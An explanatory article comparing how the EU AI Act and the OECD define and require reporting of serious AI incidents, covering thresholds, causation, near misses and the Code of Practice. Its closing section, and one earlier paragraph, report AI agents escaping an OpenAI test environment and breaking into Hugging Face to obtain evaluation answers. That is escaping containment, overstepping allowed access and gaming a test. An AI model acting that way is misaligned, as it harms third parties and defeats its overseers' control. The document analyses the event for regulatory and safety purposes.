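# Serious AI incidents under the EU AI Act and the OECD definitions: how they differ and what critics say

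## The two definitions and what each is for

An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system harms someone or something, or nearly does. Examples include a recruitment program that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity and a medical imaging tool that misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Regulators who want to count such events or act on them need a rule for which ones qualify and another for which are serious enough to need urgent attention.

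In the first half of 2024, the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defined serious AI incidents in nearly the same words. The EU put its definition of a "serious incident" into the AI Act, a law that regulates AI according to the risk it poses. A company may have to report an event that meets this definition to a public authority within days. The OECD put its definition of a "serious AI incident" into a policy paper that imposes no obligations and offers a shared vocabulary, which governments may adopt, adapt or ignore.

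### The wording, harm by harm

The EU definition stands in Article 3(49) of the Act, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a consultation text of September 2025, reproduces it in full. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the OECD definition on the basis of work by an expert group and national delegates. Both definitions require an event that "directly or indirectly leads" to harm, and both list four harms, any one of which is enough. They part on the words in quotation marks:

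| | EU: serious incident | OECD: serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| The event | "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system | "an event, circumstance or series of events" in the "development, use or malfunction" of one or more AI systems |
| Life and health | A death, or serious harm to the health of "a person" | A death, or serious harm to the health of "a person or groups of people" |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of its "management or operation" | Serious and irreversible disruption of its "management and operation" |
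| Rights | "infringement" of obligations under "Union law" that protect "fundamental rights" | "a serious violation" of human rights, or "a serious breach" of duties under "the applicable law" that protect "fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights" |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Serious harm to property, "communities" or the environment |

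The two definitions differ most on rights. The OECD definition covers more kinds of rights than the EU's, adding labour rights, intellectual property and human rights in general, but it includes only serious violations. The EU AI Act omits the word "serious", so its definition, read literally, could include a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant. The Commission's draft guidance nevertheless interprets it as covering only serious violations.

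The opening words of the OECD definition also include development, so it covers harms that occur before anyone uses a system. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer who infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary information. That is hard to describe as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, which the EU text requires. The word "communities" widens the OECD definition further, to cover damage to democratic processes in countries that do not treat elections as critical infrastructure.

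The infrastructure clauses of the two definitions differ by one word. Read strictly, the OECD's "and" would require a disruption of both management and operation, while the EU's "or" requires a disruption of only one. The difference seems unintended. The OECD worked from a draft of the AI Act that also had "and", but the final Act has "or".

### A shared origin

The resemblance reflects the European Commission's involvement in both texts. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, and its official Irina Orssich was one of four co-chairs of the expert group on AI incidents that the OECD set up in January 2023. The other co-chairs came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House and the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Two more Commission officials commented on the paper, as did Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think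 tank at Georgetown University.

The group started from more than the EU text. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023) had already gathered terms and practices from AI and other fields to help find a precise yet adaptable definition. Perset and Aranda report that this survey covered more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, most of which are based on potential harm, actual harm or both. The OECD drew its basic distinction from that survey, using "hazard" for potential harm and "incident" for actual harm.

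The OECD's list of harms, though, draws on the draft EU AI Act. Perset and Aranda write that their definition of a serious AI incident "aligns with" the one in the draft Act, and they also name the draft as a basis for their wider definition of an AI incident. An annex reproduces the EU wording as the European Parliament adopted it on 13 March 2024. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the paper the next day. The European Commission has since promised in turn, in its draft guidance, to align EU incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible".

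So the agreement between the two texts is weak evidence that these four harms are the right ones, because one group borrowed from the other and some of the same people were involved in both. The differences are more informative. The OECD drafters had the EU wording in front of them when they added "serious" to the rights clause and "communities" to the last one, so those changes were probably deliberate.

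### Five OECD categories, one EU category

The serious AI incident is one of five categories in the OECD scheme. To see how the categories relate, suppose an ambulance service uses an AI program to rank emergency calls by urgency, and a software update introduces a fault.

- **AI hazard.** The program now ranks falls too low. A supervisor notices before any caller has to wait. Nobody comes to harm, but somebody plausibly could have. The OECD counts near misses of this kind as hazards.
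- **Serious AI hazard.** The program also ranks chest pain too low. The supervisor again notices in time, but the plausible result now includes a death.
- **AI incident.** Nobody notices. A caller with a broken wrist waits three extra hours in pain and then recovers fully.
- **Serious AI incident.** A caller with a heart attack waits for an ambulance and dies.
- **AI disaster.** The fault hits every dispatch centre in a region during a heatwave. Deaths mount, and the region cannot cope without outside help.

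Every AI disaster is also a serious AI incident, every serious AI incident is also an AI incident, and every serious AI hazard is also an AI hazard. Because the definition includes a "series of events", a year of slightly late ambulances could amount to a serious AI incident even if each delay was trivial.

The AI Act has only one category, the serious incident. Of the five episodes, it covers the heart attack and the regional collapse, and it has no separate name for the collapse. The European Commission acknowledges in the draft guidance that the Act does not define "incident" on its own and does not require reports of anything less than a serious incident. The Commission itself interprets "incident" as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as a misclassification, temporary downtime or a significant drop in accuracy.

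The term "incident" is easy to confuse because the two definitions use it differently. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it causes actual harm. Under the Commission's draft, a misclassification that hurts nobody is still an incident, though not a serious one. The OECD would call the same event a hazard if harm was plausible.

### The two reporting duties

The EU definition has legal effect through two separate duties, which fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system professionally, has a supporting role.

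Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, the uses and products that the Act regulates most strictly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Under the European Union's *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, of each member state where it occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link between system and incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An outer limit applies in any case, and it runs from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

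- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if a person has died, and here a mere suspicion of a causal link is enough to make the report due;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

If the ambulance software counts as high-risk, its provider would have at most ten days to report the fatal heart attack after learning of it. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the European Commission at once. Deployers who discover a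 serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours.

The duty to report is narrower than the definition of a serious incident. If a medical device is or contains a high-risk AI system, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, not deaths. The same restriction covers providers of many other high-risk systems if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting on them. The Commission's draft applies it to AI in water, gas, electricity and road traffic, which all have their own incident rules. On that reading, the two-day reporting limit for infrastructure applies to far fewer incidents than its wording suggests.

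The other duty, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which quotes the provision, they must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The article sets no deadline in days. The duty relies on the definition in Article 3(49), which does not quite fit because it refers to AI *systems* rather than *models*. A voluntary Code of Practice helps to address this mismatch.

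### When each duty applies

The reporting duty for general-purpose models took effect first, on 2 August 2025, and companies have begun to use the reporting channel. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI disclosed the events to both the AI Office and the public.

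When the Commission opened its consultation in September 2025, it expected Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, to apply from August 2026. EU legislators then postponed much of the high-risk regime through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026. In its recitals, they attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies, which had made compliance harder than expected.

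The Omnibus postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules that make a system "high-risk", but it does not postpone Article 73 by name. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it almost certainly has no practical effect before December 2027, because until then no system belongs to the class whose providers must report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same two dates for high-risk obligations in general.

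Three other changes in the Omnibus affect who will report, and to whom:

- Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply stay outside them unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that a company launches in November 2027 and never redesigns may therefore never come under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
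- Machinery moves to a part of Annex I to which Article 73 does not apply. The Commission's draft guidance, written before the change, still names machinery among the products it covers.
- Some high-risk reports will go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, with the same deadlines. This holds for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. A model developer that also sells a hiring tool based on its model would then deal with one office for both duties.

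### What each body wants from its definition

The European Commission gives four aims for reporting under Article 73: to warn authorities early of dangerous patterns, hold providers accountable for the safety of their products, allow timely corrective measures, and make high-risk systems transparent enough for the public to trust them. Its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice lists much the same aims. The Commission also says that limiting reports to serious incidents has an "important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that require no action from them.

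There is a reasonable case for a narrow trigger. Each notification gives the authority that receives it a seven-day deadline to act, so trivial reports would take staff away from grave ones. Companies also need to know when their legal duty to report begins. But a narrow trigger limits how well reporting can provide early warning. A provider has to report only after one of the four harms has occurred, so the report is an early warning only for people the same fault has not yet affected.

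The OECD's definitions serve a different purpose. Perset and Aranda argue that people who build, use and regulate AI must describe its failures in the same terms, "so that we can learn at an international level and prevent repeats". The definitions are meant to support a common reporting framework and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Breadth has few drawbacks for this purpose, since a wider category imposes no paperwork on anyone. Hazards belong in the scheme because people can learn as much from a failure caught in time as from one that wasn't.

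To reach agreement across borders, the OECD left the meaning of "serious" open. Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions for grading a harm, including severity, geographic scale and reversibility, but set no threshold on any of them. They write that seriousness depends on context and that "each jurisdiction may define it differently". Two governments could therefore adopt the exact OECD wording and still disagree on whether the same event was serious. The EU has a smaller version of this problem because 27 member states will apply one text. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article on the Article 73 procedure, lists uniform assessment of the threshold among the key problems.

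## Rights violations, causation and the meaning of "serious"

The EU definition leaves several of its key terms undefined. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reports "broad industry criticism" from companies that find the terms confusing when they try to build reporting procedures. Undefined terms are workable in the OECD definition because nobody has to file anything under it, but the EU's reporting duty requires clearer ones. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 therefore proposes a causation test, thresholds for each kind of harm and a set of examples. On rights and misuse, these proposals make the EU definition much narrower than the text of the Act.

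### The status of the guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline and published a draft on 26 September. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, and Interoperable Europe, an EU portal on digital public services, listed guidance on reporting serious incidents among the Commission's tasks for 2026. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page of Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, that already gives the postponed dates from the Digital Omnibus, still lists the text as a draft. The Commission's interpretations may therefore change before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Even a final version would not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, which has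 final authority to interpret the Act.

The consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the notice that opened it, the European Commission invited examples of how Article 73 overlaps with other reporting rules, a question the draft largely leaves for later. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, published an expanded version of its answers as *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) because the form had imposed "an extremely short character limit". The lab comments on the draft paragraph by paragraph, which suits the task because some of the draft's problems appear only when an example in one paragraph is compared with a rule in another.

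### Which rights violations count

The European Commission acknowledges that the rights clause lacks the word "serious", but argues that the words "intended to protect fundamental rights" call for a narrow reading because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. It would therefore limit reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). Its three examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region or homes in certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

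A limit of this kind has some merit, because much of EU law protects fundamental rights. Data protection law alone requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so a credit scoring system that relied on one outdated record could infringe an obligation that protects a Charter right. Read literally, the Act would count that lapse as a serious incident, just as it would a death. Few legislators can have wanted this, and it is normal to interpret each item in a definition in light of the term being defined, here "serious incident". The limit also brings the EU text closer to the OECD's.

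The wording of the Act supports the opposite reading. The definition uses "serious" in three of its four items and omits it from the other, and lawyers usually infer that such an omission is deliberate. EU legislators also had a recent chance to add the word if they had left it out by mistake. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus, redefined "safety component" in Article 3 and added definitions of smaller companies, but did not change the definition of a serious incident. This is modest evidence, because the Omnibus dealt with a limited set of problems. The phrase on which the Commission relies also describes the kind of law whose obligations matter, and it is hard to derive a minimum number of victims from that.

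The requirement of scale is the weakest part of the Commission's reading. If a facial recognition system matched the wrong man to a robbery and the police held him for a month, that would be a grave interference with his liberty, but under the draft it would be reportable only if the system made such mistakes often. For other harms, the Act does not require many victims. One death is enough, as is serious harm to one person's health. The OECD definition also leaves room for a single grave violation. The Act's clause was wider than the OECD's, but the Commission's reading makes it the narrower of the two for individual victims. Covering infringements that are either grave or widespread would exclude trivial cases without excluding grave violations that affect one person.

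The narrowing matters more because providers of medical devices, and of many systems in finance and infrastructure, only have to report rights infringements under Article 73. Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights also depend on these reports, because a market surveillance authority must inform them when it receives one. They can request documents from the authority on their own initiative, a power that the European Union restated in the Omnibus, but they first need a reason to ask.

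The two definitions cover more of the same rights than their wording suggests. The OECD names labour and intellectual property rights and the EU does not, but the Charter protects intellectual property and several rights of workers. The remaining difference is mostly in the source of the obligation. A breach of a purely national labour rule, such as a duty to consult staff before introducing software that monitors them, falls under the OECD's "applicable law" but not necessarily under "Union law". Perset and Aranda also read the OECD clause broadly, placing damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation under it. They class violations of authors' rights as rights violations, and violations of industrial property, such as patents, as harm to property.

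### What "directly or indirectly" means

Both definitions include indirect harm. Perset and Aranda offer no test of causation, but the European Commission counts an incident as a cause if the harm would not have happened "in its concrete form" without it. Lawyers call this a but-for test. The words "concrete form" make the test stricter on providers. If an imaging tool misses a tumour and the patient dies a year sooner than she would have with treatment, the tool is a cause of that death even if the cancer would have killed her eventually.

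An AI system can indirectly cause harm even if a human decision comes between the two. The Commission's examples of indirect causation all include such a decision: a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan, a doctor overlooks a condition because the system rated the patient low-risk, a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong score, and an employer considers only the applications that a biased program let through. This is sensible because high-risk systems often advise someone who then decides. But the test requires that the advice made a difference. If the lender would have refused the loan anyway, for reasons unrelated to the score, the score did not cause the refusal.

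The Commission adds in brackets that a provider need only find that the harm would "reasonably likely", or more probably than not, have been absent. These are different standards. If specialists put the chance that earlier treatment would have saved a patient from permanent disability at 30%, many people would call a link between the missed diagnosis and the disability reasonably likely, but nobody could call it more probable than not. Article 73 itself refers to a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, so the lower standard fits the Act better, and the final guidance could drop the other. The choice of standard matters less for deaths, because a suspicion already triggers the report.

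But-for tests have a well-known weakness when two causes are each sufficient. For example, two AI systems might separately screen applicants for a flat and both wrongly flag the same family as bad tenants. If either flag alone would have led to a refusal, the family would still have been refused without one of the systems, so on a strict but-for test neither system caused the refusal. The OECD wording handles this better because it refers to "one or more AI systems". Perset and Aranda state that an incident can arise from the interaction of several systems, including agentic ones, which act with some independence. The EU text refers to "an AI system", and the Commission's draft does not address the problem.

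### Misuse and harm during development

The European Commission interprets causation broadly, but says it should count only where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident is not due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected errors. Article 3(49) does not contain this limit. It comes from the logic of product safety law, which holds a manufacturer responsible for the uses it could anticipate. A manufacturer could foresee that a doctor might trust a confident-looking diagnosis too readily, but probably not that a hospital would feed X-rays of dogs into a program designed for humans.

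The rule is reasonable for assigning blame, but reporting is also meant to warn authorities about dangers they do not yet know of, and unexpected misuse is among the most useful things a provider could report for that purpose. The first harmful misuse of a new kind is by definition unexpected, so the provider need not report it. Other providers then do not hear of it, and can still call the same misuse unexpected when it happens to them. The provider, which has an interest in the answer, also makes the first judgement about what was foreseeable.

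Perset and Aranda take the opposite approach, defining "use" to include uses outside a system's intended purposes and any misuse, intentional or not. A fraudster who clones a voice with an AI tool and empties a pensioner's savings account causes an AI incident in the OECD's sense, however carefully the developer designed the tool. This definition suits a shared vocabulary because it lets analysts count incidents without first deciding who was at fault. It would be harder to defend as a legal trigger, since the developer may never learn of the fraud.

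The OECD definition covers harms from the development of AI systems, including copyright infringement during training. It would presumably also cover a serious psychological illness that a worker develops while labelling violent images for a training set, since its health clause includes mental health. The EU definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so it is hard to apply to this illness when there may be no system yet.

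### Thresholds for the other harms

The OECD leaves the thresholds to governments, and Perset and Aranda say little more than that the category should include "substantial, material incidents". The European Commission goes into much more detail, and some of its thresholds are much higher than others.

The threshold for serious harm to health is low. The Commission's list, adapted from guidance on medical devices, includes life-threatening illness, a new or prolonged hospital stay, chronic disease, psychological disease that keeps a person from significant life activities, temporary impairment of a body function, and unplanned treatment to prevent such impairment. Under this list, a patient who spends one extra night in hospital because of a misread scan has suffered serious harm.

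For property, the main test is whether the damaged thing can still serve its purpose. Under the draft, the damage, repair cost or loss of value should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, but passing this minimum does not by itself make damage serious. For a warehouse robot that cost €50,000, damage of €2,000 is 4% and falls short. Damage of €10,000 is 20%, but it does not meet the main test if the robot still works. The percentage fits some objects badly. A cheap lamp that melts meets both tests because it has lost all its use and 100% of its price, while a medieval altarpiece may have no meaningful purchase price. The Commission partly addresses this by including other factors, such as cultural significance, effects on people's livelihoods and whether the owner can restore the property. It adds that monetary value should generally matter to seriousness, but does not explain how to weigh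 these factors.

The draft's treatment of environmental damage is unfinished. The Commission takes criteria from existing EU directives, including the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage, and adds a short list of examples that ends in an empty placeholder.

Disruption of critical infrastructure has the highest threshold, because both definitions require it to be serious *and* irreversible. The Commission counts a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. Almost any large failure would do one of these. "Irreversible" removes most of them again. The Commission's markers include the following:

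- the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or has lost specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- water, soil or air is contaminated;
- essential records, such as patient data, are beyond reliable reconstruction;
- a critical site, such as a rail junction or a substation, is out of action and would take years to repair or replace.

Some of these markers are easier to meet than others. Rebuilding a fallen power line would meet the first, but an operator might do that in days, and few people would call the result irreversible.

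### Three cases under both definitions

The cases below assume that the EU's high-risk rules already apply and that each system is high-risk. The middle columns separate the Act's wording from the Commission's interpretation of it.

| Case | EU text, read literally | European Commission's draft | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person wrongly refused a loan | Serious incident if the refusal infringes EU rights law | Not reportable on its own | AI incident; serious only if the jurisdiction judges the harm serious |
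| Hiring tool that rejects candidates by ethnicity | Serious incident | Reportable | Serious AI incident on almost any view |
| Week-long power cut, fully repaired | No, unless it causes another listed harm | No, and other harms may not be reportable either | AI incident; serious if it causes another serious harm, for example to communities |

A bank's scoring program confuses an applicant with a namesake who defaulted, and the bank turns her down. The European Commission's draft gives nearly this case as an example of indirect causation, and it introduces the examples as ways in which an incident leads to the harms in Article 3(49). Read alone, that passage suggests that the bank should file a report. But the draft later requires large-scale interference, and this case affects only one applicant. The two passages are compatible if the example illustrates only causation, but a compliance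 officer should not have to work that out.

The other EU clauses do not cover her case, because the refusal damages nothing she owns. The OECD scheme is broader here because Perset and Aranda treat financial harm as harm to property. Her case is therefore at least an AI incident if the refusal costs her money, whether or not anyone violated her rights.

If the program marked an applicant down because of her postcode, she is probably one of many, and the Commission lists systematic rejection of applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods as a reportable violation. But a single refusal looks the same from outside whether or not the postcode caused it. To find out, someone has to compare rejection rates across neighbourhoods, and the duty to investigate in Article 73 begins only after a provider has reported a serious incident. A separate duty to monitor systems on the market may lead a careful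 provider to look earlier, but the scale requirement still gives providers an incentive not to look closely.

The definitions agree on the hiring tool, which discards qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, so the employer never sees their files. A rejected applicant might not have got the job anyway, but the harm "in its concrete form" is exclusion from the competition, which would not have happened without the tool. The Commission uses this example to illustrate both causation and rights violations. Under the OECD definition, discrimination at work is a violation of human rights and very likely also a breach of labour rights.

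Even so, two details could change the result under the EU AI Act. "Large scale" has no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a tool that has screened twelve applicants for one small firm would qualify. Also, if the employer caused the bias by retraining the tool on its own past hires in a way the provider had not anticipated, the provider could argue that this was unexpected use and report nothing. Under the OECD definition, the same facts would still be a serious AI incident.

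Suppose a fault in an AI system that balances an electricity grid blacks out a city for a week. Engineers reset the software, replace some standard parts, and restore the whole supply. The disruption is serious but reversible, so it does not meet the infrastructure clause of either definition. It still counts as an AI incident, the OECD's wider category, which requires only disruption. It could also count as a serious AI incident under the OECD's reference to communities, which the EU text lacks. If the blackout kills someone who depends on a ventilator at home, the event meets both definitions.

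The provider may not have to report that death under Article 73. Electricity has its own incident rules, so the European Commission would require providers in that sector to report only rights violations. Its example is a system that uses a proxy for household income to decide which districts lose power, and so repeatedly cuts off poor areas. On this reading, the provider would have to report those power cuts as an AI incident under EU law, but not a blackout that affects everyone and kills a patient.

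This reading is hard to reconcile with the Act, which restricts the exemption to *providers* that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting duties. A utility that builds its own software may clearly qualify, but the Commission's wording exempts the whole sector, including software companies that sell to utilities and may have no such duties. The reading also makes an earlier part of the draft hard to understand, where the Commission tells providers to send an initial report within two days if they cannot yet say whether a disruption is irreversible. On the second day of the blackout nobody would know, so the provider should report under that advice, even though the later exemption would excuse it from reporting.

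## Near misses, hazards and the most capable models

Article 73 of the EU AI Act always requires some harm to have occurred, even if its full extent is still unknown, as on the second day of a citywide blackout. The OECD's hazard category includes events and conditions that have harmed nobody. This difference matters most for the most capable general-purpose models, because a report that arrives after a catastrophic cyberattack comes too late to prevent it.

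### Uncertain causes and unrealised harm

The "reasonable likelihood" standard in Article 73 applies when harm has occurred but its cause is uncertain, while the OECD's hazard category covers cases where it is uncertain whether any harm will follow.

Suppose a high-risk AI system that ranks emergency calls gives low priority to two callers who are having strokes. The first caller dies, but heavy snow delayed every ambulance that night, so help might have come too late anyway. The provider must still report the death, because a suspected link to the system is enough when someone has died. In the second case, a dispatcher spots the mistake and sends an ambulance in time. The OECD would call this a serious AI hazard. Article 73 requires no report, and a lower standard of proof for causation would not change that, because nobody was harmed.

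Article 20 of the Act provides another route for reporting some dangers of this kind. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities. This duty could apply if the second call exposed a fault likely to recur. But it depends on the provider judging the system to be dangerous, not on the event itself, and it does not cover general-purpose models.

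### The case for reporting near misses

In the CSET paper *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) argue that companies should have to report near misses as well as incidents, and that reporting hazards should be voluntary. They adopt the OECD's definition of an AI incident but split the OECD's hazard category into near misses and hazards. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because someone intervened. Their example is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car is at the intersection. They reserve "hazard" for an unsafe condition that has not yet produced an event, such as the same fault in a car still in the garage.

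Their main argument is that near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome. The software fault is the same whether or not another car was crossing, so engineers can learn about it from either event. Near misses also reveal new risks earlier. And when someone or something prevented the harm, the report shows which safeguard worked, which is hard to learn from cases where every safeguard failed.

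Dixon and Frase also list what a report should contain:

- whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, and of what type;
- the mechanism, with technical causes such as faulty data kept apart from human ones such as deliberate abuse;
- severity, including the number of people exposed, the duration and whether anyone can remedy the harm;
- technical documentation of the system and its data;
- the context, including the purpose of the system and the safeguards already in place;
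- the people and organisations involved, the response, and an assessment of the ethical impact.

A company reporting a near miss has to guess at some of these entries because no harm occurred. It can count the pedestrians near an intersection, for example, but it can only estimate how badly a car would have injured them. Dixon and Frase recommend an independent investigation agency to establish facts that are not apparent when the first report is filed. Near misses would probably need such an agency more than other events would.

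The usual objection to reporting near misses is that there would be too many reports. Where safeguards work, near misses greatly outnumber harms. A dispatcher might overrule the ambulance program twenty times a week, mostly over small differences of judgement, and somebody would have to decide which of those calls nearly went wrong. The extra reports would also add to the burden on authorities, which is the Commission's reason for limiting reports to serious incidents. Companies already face several overlapping reporting duties, and A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's efforts to limit the resulting "reporting fatigue".

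Arnold and Llerena (2026) answer much of this well in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They argue that a law can cover more events if it requires less information about each one. Companies could anonymise many events and report them together at regular intervals, while the most serious cases would still require urgent, detailed reports. The ambulance provider, for example, might send a quarterly summary of serious errors that dispatchers caught. This would make near misses less work to report, but the provider would still need a way to recognise them.

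### A test that staff can apply

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies should report near misses and other precursors of harm. Ortega credits the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard with including them, but objects that the phrase "could plausibly lead to" gives a company no clear procedure for deciding whether to report. Ortega imagines staff who realise that someone will use their AI system to amplify an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on call knows much about cybersecurity or water systems, the staff may be unable to tell whether the attack could plausibly threaten national security.

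Older industries have solved this with specific reporting triggers. Ortega describes a US nuclear operator that notified its regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment facility, which limits the release of radiation after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, and the operator did not have to estimate the chance of one because the failure was itself reportable.

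Nobody has a comparable list of components for AI models, so Ortega would have companies write their own reporting triggers in advance. Before releasing a highly capable system, a company would prepare a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose extreme risks. After release, it would report any event that weakens a claim in that argument within 24 hours of discovering it. Suppose a company has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help a technically skilled person without cyber expertise carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure, then finds the system guiding someone through that attack on an electrical substation. The company would have to report this even if the attack caused no power cut, because it weakens the claim.

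Companies have a reason to claim little, because each claim may later oblige them to file a report. Ortega acknowledges this problem and suggests that a government agency review the cases before release, to make sure they include at least broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But staff who cannot tell whether an attack could plausibly cause grave harm will not find it much easier to judge whether it shows that the cyber risk is unacceptable. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

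The proposal works best with specific claims, which companies have the most reason to leave out. It therefore depends on a reviewer with enough expertise and power to insist on them. It also covers only threats to national security from publicly released systems, although Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for internal use as well.

### What the Code of Practice requires

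The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not cover Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Much of the detail they need is in the Code of Practice, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*. Companies that sign the Code commit to sending the AI Office an initial report after learning that their model was involved in an incident. As under Article 73, they have 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the other listed harms. The Code adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

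The standard of causation is also the same as in Article 73. The company then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Its commitment on incident reporting does not require providers to report a near miss on its own. The commitment mentions near misses only in the last of nine items that a provider must track, document and report about a serious incident. That item covers patterns that may be connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses", and the initial report need not include it. If an attacker used a model to shut down a hospital's computers after several failed attempts, the provider should eventually tell the AI Office about any failed attempts it had noticed,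 but if every attempt had failed, this commitment would require no report. A careful provider will still keep some record of near misses, because it would struggle to reconstruct a pattern after an incident.

It is unclear whether the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers a breach that causes none of the four harms in Article 3(49). A breach is not itself one of those harms, and the Code gives the Act's definitions precedence over its own terms, so on a strict reading a breach without such harm is not reportable. But the theft of model weights seldom injures anyone or damages property at the time, and the drafters would have had little reason to set a deadline that almost never applied. They probably meant a serious breach to count by itself. However, a voluntary code cannot widen the Act, so this reading offers little help against a company that has not signed the Code.

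The rules and proposals compare as follows:

| | Serious harm has occurred | Near miss | Unsafe condition, no event yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Report | No report | No report |
| Code of Practice, incident commitment | Report | Only as part of a report on a related serious incident | No report |
| OECD definitions (no duty to report) | Serious AI incident | AI hazard | AI hazard |
| Dixon and Frase | Compulsory report | Compulsory report | Voluntary report |
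| Ortega | Report if it weakens a claim in the safety case | The same | The same, if the company discovers it |

### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 were hard to fit into these definitions. According to Arnold and Llerena, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later.

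The case fits the OECD definitions fairly easily. They cover harm during development, so the intrusion was an AI incident if the cost of dealing with it counts as harm to Hugging Face's property. Each government could decide whether it was a serious incident. If OpenAI had stopped the agents after they left the test environment but before they reached anyone else, the escape would still have been a hazard.

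The EU definition is harder to apply. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and a website that hosts AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The remaining criteria are serious harm to property, which is doubtful, and an infringement of fundamental rights, which might apply if the agents reached personal data. The incident fits much better under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

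Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The concern is reasonable, because the case for calling the event a serious incident depended heavily on the agents' choice of target. If they had found the answers on an open web page, or had broken only into OpenAI's own servers, the company's containment would have failed just as badly, and regulators would still want to know about it. But with no outside victim, there would have been much less reason to call the event a serious incident.

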